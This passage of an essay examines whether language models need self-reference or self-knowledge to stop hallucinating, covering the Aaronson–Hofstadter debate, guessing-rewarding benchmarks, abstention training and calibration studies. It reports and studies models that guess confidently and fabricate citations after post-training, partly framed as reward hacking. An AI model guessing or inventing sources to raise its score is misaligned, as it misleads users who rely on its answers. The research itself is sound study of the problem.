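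According to a forum commenter, Aaronson replied that Conway's Game of Life would also be self-referential by this standard. The Game of Life is a grid of on-or-off cells. A fixed rule computes each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its eight neighbours, so each generation of the grid is the input for the next. The commenter didn't see why this was an objection. The Game of Life is Turing complete, meaning it can serve as a universal computer. If Turing completeness isn't enough for self-reference, the commenter asked, wouldn't it follow that no computer could ever be intelligent?

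Universality does not make a system self-referential, because a system that can host self-reference need not contain any. Someone could build a pattern in the Game of Life that computes with a description of itself, but a single blinking line under the same rule does not do this. Very simple systems can also be universal. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, shows that a row of cells can imitate a universal system by alternating three rules that are trivial on their own. If universality were enough, that row of cells would also be self-referential, and the term would not help explain why chatbots invent facts.

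A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it receives. If a user supplied exactly the same tokens, including the chat markers and the text the model had generated, the network would compute exactly the same thing. So the loop makes the network refer to a text that happens to be its own, rather than to itself. Pretraining does little to teach it to treat that text as special, because it predicts other people's writing and generates none. But in reinforcement learning the network generates long responses and its reward depends on their outcome, so it could learn to treat its earlier words as evidence about its own reliability.

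Johnson and colleagues point out that the loop is also a transformer's only route from its late layers back to its early ones. Another participant in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* compared this restriction to amnesia, in which one forgets every thought on uttering a word and remembers only what one said. The comparison overstates the loss for the later layers, but it is about right for the first. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loop can carry only 17 bits per token at most. Still, if a model writes that it is unsure of a date, every layer can use that doubt from then on. The loop could therefore be part of a working self-monitor, provided that something in the network produces the doubt.

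Others on the forum objected that not every loop is a strange loop. Hofstadter seems to agree. He told a correspondent, in a letter that Marcus reproduced in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, that "recursion" as language-model enthusiasts use the word isn't what he means.

### Supervision by other models

Alexis Hunt, the first commenter on Aaronson's post, didn't really dispute the conclusion but doubted that current systems have no trace of self-reference. Developers use some models to supervise the training of others, for instance by having one model grade another's responses and using the grades as rewards. Hunt called this a limited kind of "external introspection", short of real introspection.

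How much this concession matters depends on what the grader checks. Using one model to grade poems by another company's model introduces no self-reference. But if developers grade a model's statements of confidence against its own record of right and wrong answers, they are training it on facts about itself. That is self-reference by design, even though the finished network has no extra part. The bootstrapping paradox that Yona and colleagues describe calls for this kind of training, tied to what one particular model knows. Aaronson's claim that nobody needed self-reference in training may be true of conversation but false of knowing when to say "I don't know".

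Hunt also wasn't convinced that models can't introspect, though they can easily make up an account of their own thinking, and perhaps people do too. In a recent conversation, a stray Russian word appeared in a model's response. When Hunt asked why, the model answered that this was probably a known glitch in multilingual models. That may well be correct, but anyone who had read about multilingual models could have given the same answer.

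## The objection that the claim is a straw man

Each side can accuse the other of attacking a view that nobody holds. Some readers of Hofstadter say that he used self-reference to explain consciousness and the sense of self, and never made it a condition of intelligence. If they are right, Aaronson has refuted something Hofstadter didn't claim. The statement that "transformers lack a self-referential component" may also misrepresent the research on hallucination, much of which concerns weak or unused self-knowledge rather than a missing component.

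### What Hofstadter means by a strange loop

A strange loop is a series of steps that each seem to lead up a level but end where they began. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* mentions one of Hofstadter's examples, M. C. Escher's picture of hands drawing hands. An artist is normally a level above the drawing, but here each hand both draws and is drawn.

Hofstadter's most important example is a proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about *Principia Mathematica*, a system in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter approaches the proof through the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The theorems of *Principia* grow in a similar way, from a few axioms and a few rules that depend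 only on the shapes of the symbols.

Gödel gave every formula a code number, so the theorems correspond to a set of numbers generated by fixed rules. A formula about numbers could then also be about formulas. He constructed one that means, in effect, that the formula with code number g has no proof, where g is its own code number.

The Fibonacci sequence also uses its output as input, but no number in it refers to the sequence, so it is recursive without being a strange loop. This may be part of why Hofstadter is unimpressed by talk of "recursion" in chatbots.

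Hofstadter's central example is a case of self-reference that the system's designers tried to prevent. Whitehead and Russell wanted to keep self-reference out because it leads to paradoxes, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, but Gödel found it in their system anyway. Hofstadter writes that the system's "audacious architects" had "strictly banished" it. Aaronson makes nearly the same point as the book he is arguing against when he says that the axioms of set theory can prove theorems about themselves although nobody designed them to.

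### Consciousness or intelligence?

A commenter called The Many told Aaronson that he was confusing cognition with consciousness, and that Hofstadter had used self-reference to explain only consciousness. Several people on the programmers' forum remembered Hofstadter's books the same way.

Hofstadter's own accounts of his aims largely support the objection. In the preface to the twentieth-anniversary edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter (1999) asks what a self is and how one can come out of stuff "as selfless as a stone or a puddle". In 2007, he wrote that his overarching goal had been to relate the human self and the mystery of consciousness to Gödel's discovery. He complained that people liked the book for all sorts of reasons but seldom for this one, and that he felt as if he had shouted a message into an empty chasm. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a sceptical review of the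 2007 book in Physics World, also notes his disappointment. Aaronson attributes the thesis about intelligence to "many readers, including me", and Hofstadter would probably say that those readers had missed the main point.

They had not invented the thesis, though. In the introduction to the 1979 edition, Hofstadter wrote that strange loops in which rules change themselves are "at the core of intelligence". He was discussing flexibility, and his point was that an intelligent being needs rules for changing its rules when they stop working, and further rules for changing those. An essay on the science website Edge similarly puts recursion at the core of all intelligence, on the grounds that organisms need to refer to a procedure, and keep the reference distinct from the procedure's contents, to model the world and even themselves.

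Hofstadter also does not separate consciousness from thought as sharply as his defenders do. The Many describes consciousness as a witness to thoughts, not their driver. But chapter 19 of *I Am a Strange Loop* is titled "Consciousness = Thinking", and the book's cover describes the "I" as a loop in which symbols seem to push particles around. If consciousness and thinking are the same, a theory of one is a theory of the other, so a machine that could think without a strange loop would be a problem for both.

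The charge against Aaronson is therefore about half right. Hofstadter's main subject was the self, but he did connect strange loops with intelligence. Hofstadter didn't say that anyone would have to engineer them, as Aaronson concedes in the same post. Yet Aaronson wants to discard, along with geocentrism and phlogiston, the idea that convincing conversational intelligence requires *explicit* self-reference, and he names nobody who held it in that form.

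Aaronson's evidence refutes the claim only if the claim includes the word "explicit", and that version isn't Hofstadter's. Without the word, the claim is close to one that Hofstadter made in 1979, but a strange loop might have formed during training, and the design of the transformer can't rule this out. In Hofstadter's picture of the brain, the "I" is a symbol in a network of abstractions far above the level of neurons, so it would not appear in a list of a network's parts. Aaronson may well be right to doubt that the idea is useful, which is a reason to ignore the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

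### What changed Hofstadter's mind

Hofstadter's own remarks would have been a better target for Aaronson. In the 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said he would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, from the first layer to the last, as they do in language models. He said this had completely surprised him and didn't make sense to him, but that this only showed he was naive.

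This expectation was about wiring, not self-reference. A thermostat, for example, is part of a loop but doesn't represent itself, and a system without loops in its wiring can still process a description of itself. But the expectation covered thinking as well as consciousness, and he says language models proved it wrong.

Some participants in the discussion below the transcript thought he had conceded too much, since a transformer rereads its own output. One concluded that the worst way to question a model is to demand a "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation, because the model then has to answer before it has written any reasoning it could use. Hofstadter's description is accurate for the single pass that produces that first word, but not for a long answer.

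In the same interview he said he had thought machines were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind, and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He wondered whether the mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. He also considered whether a machine could deserve the word "I". A pharmacy's telephone robot that says "Gotcha" did not seem to him to have an "I", but he felt there was something more to GPT-4, and he worried that real selves might already be emerging.

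Hofstadter was much more skeptical in a later letter, which Marcus published. He had received dozens of emails from people who believed that a chatbot had become conscious and who included passages of its writing as proof. He thought the passages sounded like rehashed science fiction about conscious robots, and found nothing in them that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". Being an "I", he wrote, is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, curiosity and the fear of death.

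The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. In the interview Hofstadter was reacting to what the models can do in general, whereas in the letter he was judging particular passages that people had sent him as evidence of consciousness, so he could be awed by the models and still find the passages boring. He also links consciousness with thinking both times, as the title of chapter 19 would suggest. In 2023 he credited the models with deep thinking and worried about selves, and in the letter he found neither thinking nor a self in the passages. Still, the letter complicates Aaronson's portrait of a man who accepts that "true conversational intelligence" has arrived by a shortcut, because Hofstadter grants that the passages are fluent but takes their fluency as a sign that nobody is thinking.

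None of this supports the claim that language models invent facts because they lack self-reference. Hofstadter did say in 2023 that the models still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he didn't attribute those mistakes to the lack of a strange loop. He added that people "forget things all the time", confuse things and contradict themselves. People are his prime example of strange loops, so on his view having one doesn't protect against error.

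### Does anyone hold the strong claim about hallucination?

Some researchers do say that the ability is missing, so the claim is not a straw man. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models have any metacognition, and Park blames hallucination on the lack of it.

Most of the others make a weaker or different claim. Kalai and colleagues, for example, blame hallucination on missing facts and training that rewards guessing, which would make a self-model largely irrelevant. The table sorts the positions by proposed cause and gives a finding that would count against each.

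| Position | Who holds it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring is absent from the architecture, and training has not supplied it | Quattrociocchi and colleagues; Park | Trained transformers that use internal information about their own reliability |
| It is present but unreliable | Yona and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues; *Automatic Minds* | Internal signals that separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, or not at all |
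| It is present but unused | Upreti and colleagues, about the models inside AI agents | Models that already hedge and decline as well as their internal signals allow |
| It is beside the point, because the errors have another main cause | Kalai and colleagues; Ackermann and Emanuilov | A large fall in errors after a change that improved only self-knowledge |
| It is beside the point for intelligence, if it has to be built in | Aaronson | An intellectual task that models cannot do until someone builds self-reference in |

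It is much harder to find one person who believes that a self-model is missing, that this causes hallucination, and that adding one would cure it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect little from added components. Park comes closest, blaming hallucination on something missing and proposing a remedy, but the remedy is a memory module rather than a self-model. The forum commenter who blamed hallucination on a "lack of self reference" used almost the exact words in dispute but proposed no cure.

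Other people on that forum used the same words for different complaints. One said that a model refers only to an old, frozen description of itself, and that real awareness would probably include continuous learning from its own experience. Another expected a built-in "self-referential learning loop" to produce a form of consciousness, and didn't mention errors. A third located the missing self-reference in a model's finances, because running it costs money and its earnings determine whether it keeps running. A system could meet any of these descriptions and still get facts wrong, such as the date of a battle.

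The strong claim is not a straw man, but its full form is a composite that few researchers would endorse. The published discrimination scores are evidence against the claim that models completely lack metacognition, but they don't refute Yona and colleagues, who object only that the scores are too low. A critic who disproves the strongest version and then dismisses the whole concern has not answered the best-supported version.

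### Intelligence and reliability

Aaronson and the forum commenter disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Aaronson is talking about whether self-reference is needed for intelligence, and the commenter about whether it is needed for reliability, meaning that users can depend on the answers. It is quite possible that a model can be intelligent without built-in self-reference but needs some form of self-knowledge to be reliable.

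Aaronson bases his case on tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". Something outside the model can often judge them, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem on one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent. In 30 attempts it has a 96% chance of finding at least one solution, and a checker will pick it out even if the model has no idea which attempt was right.

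Without the checker, the model has to give a single answer. If neither the model nor the user can tell right attempts from wrong ones, choosing one at random gives a right answer only 10% of the time. A model that could perfectly recognize its own successes would still score 96%. That ability adds nothing to the score when a checker is available. Impressive results on checkable tasks are therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't require built-in self-reference, but weak evidence about whether a model can recognize its own errors.

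This doesn't prove the forum commenter right. Reliability can also come from outside the model, as it does with the checker, so at most a model needs self-knowledge when no person or other system can check its work. "Self-knowledge" here means an estimate of whether an answer is right, which a model might learn without any new component.

The distinction is also less clear for long tasks than for single questions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the figure rises to 90%. Catching its own mistakes is therefore part of a model's ability to do long tasks. Hunt, in the first comment on Aaronson's post, notes that models can already review their work before submitting a final version, and suggests that one could call this a kind of strange loop.

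Much of that review may be ordinary proofreading, which requires no more of a self-model than checking a stranger's work. But if some of it depends on the model's estimate of where it tends to go wrong, then learned self-monitoring already contributes to the intelligence that Aaronson admires. He could accept this and keep his main point, because nobody would have had to build the self-monitoring in.

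## The rival explanation: missing facts and training that rewards guessing

Another account explains hallucination without assuming that models lack a self-model. It holds that pretraining fails to teach a model many facts but leaves it likely to make statements about them anyway, and that later training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The suggested remedy is to stop rewarding guessing, but this works only if a model has some way of telling when it is likely to be wrong.

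### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) starts from a conflict between predicting text and writing true text. Its example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat such sentences as fairly likely, because people often write them. But a program that makes one up at random will almost certainly write something false. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and the model then uses the same probabilities to generate text.

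Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Their definition concerns how often a model makes a statement, which is separate from whether its stated confidence is calibrated.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that each give someone's birthday. Of these, 800 are about celebrities whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and 200 are about people who each appear only once. We can estimate how often the next such sentence will be about somebody new by taking out each sentence in turn and checking whether its person appears in the other 999. For 200 of the sentences, the person does not, so the estimate is 20%. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

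About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be about people whose birthdays it has never encountered. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days, and it will be wrong about these people 364 times out of 365. Almost 20% of all its birthday statements will be false, even though every sentence in the training text was true.

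The general bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, assuming all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If M is 20%, miscalibration is 2%, plausible falsehoods outnumber truths by a million to one and n is one million, the bound is 20 − 2 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 17%.

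The bound doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. It would also apply to a network with a built-in self-model if that network generated text with calibrated probabilities. The model in the birthday example already represents its ignorance perfectly by giving each day a probability of 1/365. The error arises when the software picks one of those days and prints it. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect even an ideal superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict text.

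The bound covers less than the paper's title suggests. It does not explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong or hallucinate about the kinds of facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. Publications are among those facts, since even an uncited paper tends to appear on several web pages. The invented court cases that got some lawyers fined probably have another cause, such as a model having too little capacity to store all its training data. The bound also concerns base models. Post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated in this sense, so Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

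Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which are much simpler than transformers. A bigram model chooses each item from a table of how often it followed the previous one. These models have no self-model, yet as the share of one-off facts in their training data, which consisted of facts about films, rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples, as few as 5% of them. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, with significant reductions in six of the eight configurations tested.

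### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks: generating a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take it. An item counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then:

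error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold in the model's output and their total probability in real text. If a model gets 10% of the test wrong, V/E is 1% and δ is 2%, at least 17% of what it generates is false.

The 2 appears because half the test items are falsehoods, so each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If a model misjudges a falsehood as valid, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. The model can also misjudge valid statements as false. Each of those has a probability of at most 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E. But a calibrated model gives statements in this low range about as much total probability as they have in real text,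 so falsehoods must make up the rest.

For one-off facts, the new theorem replaces the 300 in the earlier bound with a 2. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so the old correction was 300/364, or 82%, which left no bound at all. The new correction is 2/364, or about half a percent.

The inequality holds regardless of why valid and false statements are hard to tell apart. Sometimes the model is poor at the task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat errors from their training text.

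Missing data is part of the reason a model can't judge its own statements, though such judging sounds like monitoring. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, self-knowledge can't supply it. Self-knowledge could only reveal that the model doesn't know the date.

A system can avoid all such errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise gives the ability to abstain as the reason hallucinations aren't inevitable.

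### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think post-training has failed to teach models to abstain because of how the field grades them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always does better on average.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The model that guesses scores higher, 70 to 60, despite making 30 errors.

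Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

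They propose instead that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score is positive only when p is above 75%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Under this rule the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that declined 40 questions keeps its 60 points. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90%, 1 point at 50%, and nothing at zero, as in the ordinary exam.

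### Does post-training cause the guessing?

Some evidence fits the claim that training rewards guessing. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, according to a chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four families of small open models. Between instruction tuning and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four families, by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy and discrimination hardly changed. The architecture didn't change between those stages, so a missing component can't explain the increase.

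Invented citations are a useful test case because the bound on one-off facts doesn't explain most of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine to 12 open models from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

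This doesn't establish that rewards were the cause. Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The experiment also didn't change any rewards. Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following alone could produce the same results, since a model that has learned to do what it's asked will supply citations whether or not it has real ones.

### What the scoring rule presupposes

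To follow a 75% rule, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer is right. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) base their reply to Kalai and colleagues, *Incentives or Ontology?*, on this point. They argue that the incentive account assumes transformers have access to their own uncertainty, and that such access is impossible. In their view, a low token probability shows that a pattern was rare in the training text, not that the model recognizes its ignorance, and rewarding "I don't know" would only teach the model another string of words to produce in certain contexts.

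They are right that the account makes this assumption, and it can be tested. A model that gets 60% of its answers right but can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones would give every answer the same 60% chance of being correct. It should answer every question when the confidence threshold is 50% and decline every question when the threshold is 75%. Changing the reward could move such a model from answering everything to declining everything, but it couldn't make the model decline mainly the questions it would get wrong.

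Their objection to token probabilities is weaker. The scoring rule works with any number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whether or not it amounts to self-knowledge in any deep sense. How common a pattern was in training could well be a decent guide to whether an answer is right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested their own "Licensing Oracle", a program outside the transformer that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers. As with search, this success is not evidence that transformers lack an internal estimate.

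### Changing the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *TruthRL*, training versions of the same model with different rewards. One version earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other had the same rewards, except that "I don't know" earned 0. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answering without a search tool.

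| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| "I don't know" scores the same as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| "I don't know" scores better than an error | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The first reward eliminated abstention and increased errors. The second cut errors to less than a third of their level under the first, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. *KARL* (2026) also found that two-valued rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

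The abstentions were also selective. If the third version had declined 48.5% of the questions at random, its accuracy would have been about 19% rather than 31%, assuming that both trained versions knew roughly the same facts. On the CRAG benchmark, the model declined 45% of the questions, yet its accuracy was only four points lower than with the first reward, so one very hard set of questions doesn't explain the result. This selectivity is hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer cannot determine when to abstain.

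In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on difficult competition mathematics, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for errors that they varied. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and declined almost none. A penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a 50% threshold, reduced errors to 6.25% and right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell by about 26 percentage points while its errors fell by fewer than nine. The model's estimate of whether it would be right was good enough to remove nearly half the errors with little loss of right answers, but not most of the rest, which fits the weak signal that Yona and colleagues describe.

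On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made an even smaller model decline every puzzle, which is the correct behavior for a model whose confidence never reaches the required 95%.

These experiments changed a training reward, whereas Kalai and colleagues want to change the leaderboards and expect developers to follow. The results support the claim that rewards affect guessing, but they don't show whether new benchmarks would lead companies to change their rewards.

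### Stating the rule in the prompt

Announcing a penalty for wrong answers has much less effect than training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they could abstain and would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later found that four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

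Moon tested separately whether models abstain at all and whether they respond to the stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, 12 small open models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording, but someone who saw only the 91% might have thought they were following the threshold.

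The same models contained a usable estimate of whether their answers were correct. Moon showed each model its own answer in a fresh chat, asked whether it was correct, and adjusted the resulting probabilities to fit the model's record of right and wrong answers. A program outside the model then applied the threshold. At 50% it let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. At 75% it let through 17%, with 82% correct, and at 90% it let through 4%, with 89% correct. So at least part of the failure was one of control rather than monitoring. However, the adjustment didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at 75% than if it had declined every question.

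Selective abstention doesn't have to come from self-knowledge, either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. Training on its own labels worked no better than training on a different model's, so Moon concluded that it had learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. The abstention was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, however, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's.

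Defenders of built-in self-reference could argue that the training results support their view, since these rewards provide the model-specific training that the bootstrapping paradox calls for. Such training might create the estimate it needs rather than bring out one that already existed. But Wei and colleagues have some evidence that the estimate existed beforehand. Before they trained Llama, they sampled many responses to each question and took the most common one. As they sampled more responses, they got fewer wrong answers and more abstentions.

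## Whether models already carry information about what they know

Repeated sampling, which Wei and colleagues used, works with any system whose answers vary, whether or not it has a self-model. To have a self-model, the network itself has to compute something about its own knowledge while it processes a question, and the result has to affect what it writes.

### Predicting success before answering

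In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion weights carry information about what they know. Nearly all the models had only been pretrained, so nobody had taught them to hedge or refuse.

In one experiment, a model answered a question, then was shown its answer and asked to label it true or false. The experiment used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, the largest model was fairly well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Its judgments of short answers improved further when the prompt included several of its other attempts at the same question.

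A model can judge whether George Washington was the first US president using facts about the world, without representing itself. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also had models predict their success from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. They then added a small output unit to the network and trained the whole network to predict the share of its answers that would be correct. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could answer from those it couldn't.

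| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to quite different tasks, but its predictions on them were often poorly calibrated. On story completion, for example, the version trained only on trivia gave low predictions to everything. P(IK) also rose when relevant text was supplied, though it had never been trained on such cases. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

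Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) just measures how hard a question is for anyone. They took two models, A and B, of the same size and design but trained on different text, and kept only the trivia questions that exactly one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. General difficulty can't produce this pattern, because the two models ranked the two sets of questions in opposite orders.

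The gap is only about six points, though. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's record. Predictions of B's successes scored 0.87 when training started from B and 0.85 when it started from A. For A's successes, the starting model made no difference. Most of what P(IK) captured was therefore available to another model of similar ability, so these models showed very little privileged access.

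Training P(IK) changed the whole network, so it may have created some of the information it was meant to find. The true-or-false experiment doesn't have this problem. It shows that pretraining alone gives a model some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is evidence against the premise that training has produced no substitute for a built-in monitor.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase this ability. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences, and found their confidence badly miscalibrated. But dividing the models' scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed the calibration on three different sets of questions. Dividing every score by the same number adds no information about which questions are hard, so the scores must still have contained that information. Moon's finding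 that preference training barely changed discrimination supports the same conclusion.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

None of this shows how a network might use such information, but *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reported an early finding about part of the mechanism. It identified patterns in models' activations that indicate whether a model recognizes a particular athlete or film, and showed that adding these patterns could make a model refuse to answer a question.

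Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. They built a more readable imitation of part of the network from 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for something recognizable, such as a word, a sport or an apology. For a given prompt, they worked out which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They then checked the resulting diagram by raising or lowering the activity of features in the original model.

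Their main example concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat markers, the model guessed "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. The difference came about in these steps:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
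2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The mention of sport activates features that favour naming one, but the push towards an apology is stronger.
4. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

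When the researchers raised the activation of the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Lowering the activation of the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features that had been active for Michael Jordan were active here too, though more weakly, and they inhibited the refusal features. The model refused when the researchers suppressed these "known answer" features strongly enough. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence, and none of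 the "known answer" features were active.

So the model had recognized Karpathy's name without knowing the titles of his papers. Once the refusal was off, it produced the most plausible title it could, just as it had produced a sport for Batkin outside the chat format. This circuit fits the definition of a learned self-model, because it contains information about what the model knows and uses that information to control whether the model answers. It is crude because it treats recognizing a name as a sign of knowing the answer, which fails when the model knows who someone is but not the detail in question. On this account, some hallucinations come from an incorrect self-knowledge signal, so they would not be evidence that the signal is missing.

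The features could represent only how famous a name is, and nothing about the model. Fame and frequency in the training text nearly always go together, and the experiments don't separate them. The P(IK) experiments have the same ambiguity with question difficulty. This matters in both cases because another model could judge fame or difficulty equally well.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. Artificially increasing the activity of the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required interventions much stronger than naturally occurring activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

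The Karpathy example is also dated. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published tests of language models on 20 newer models. In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited did not exist. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. Models still hallucinate on niche subjects, but less than before. These tests don't show whether the newer models have a better signal of what they know or just know more papers.

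### Do probes detect truth or the model's own verdict?

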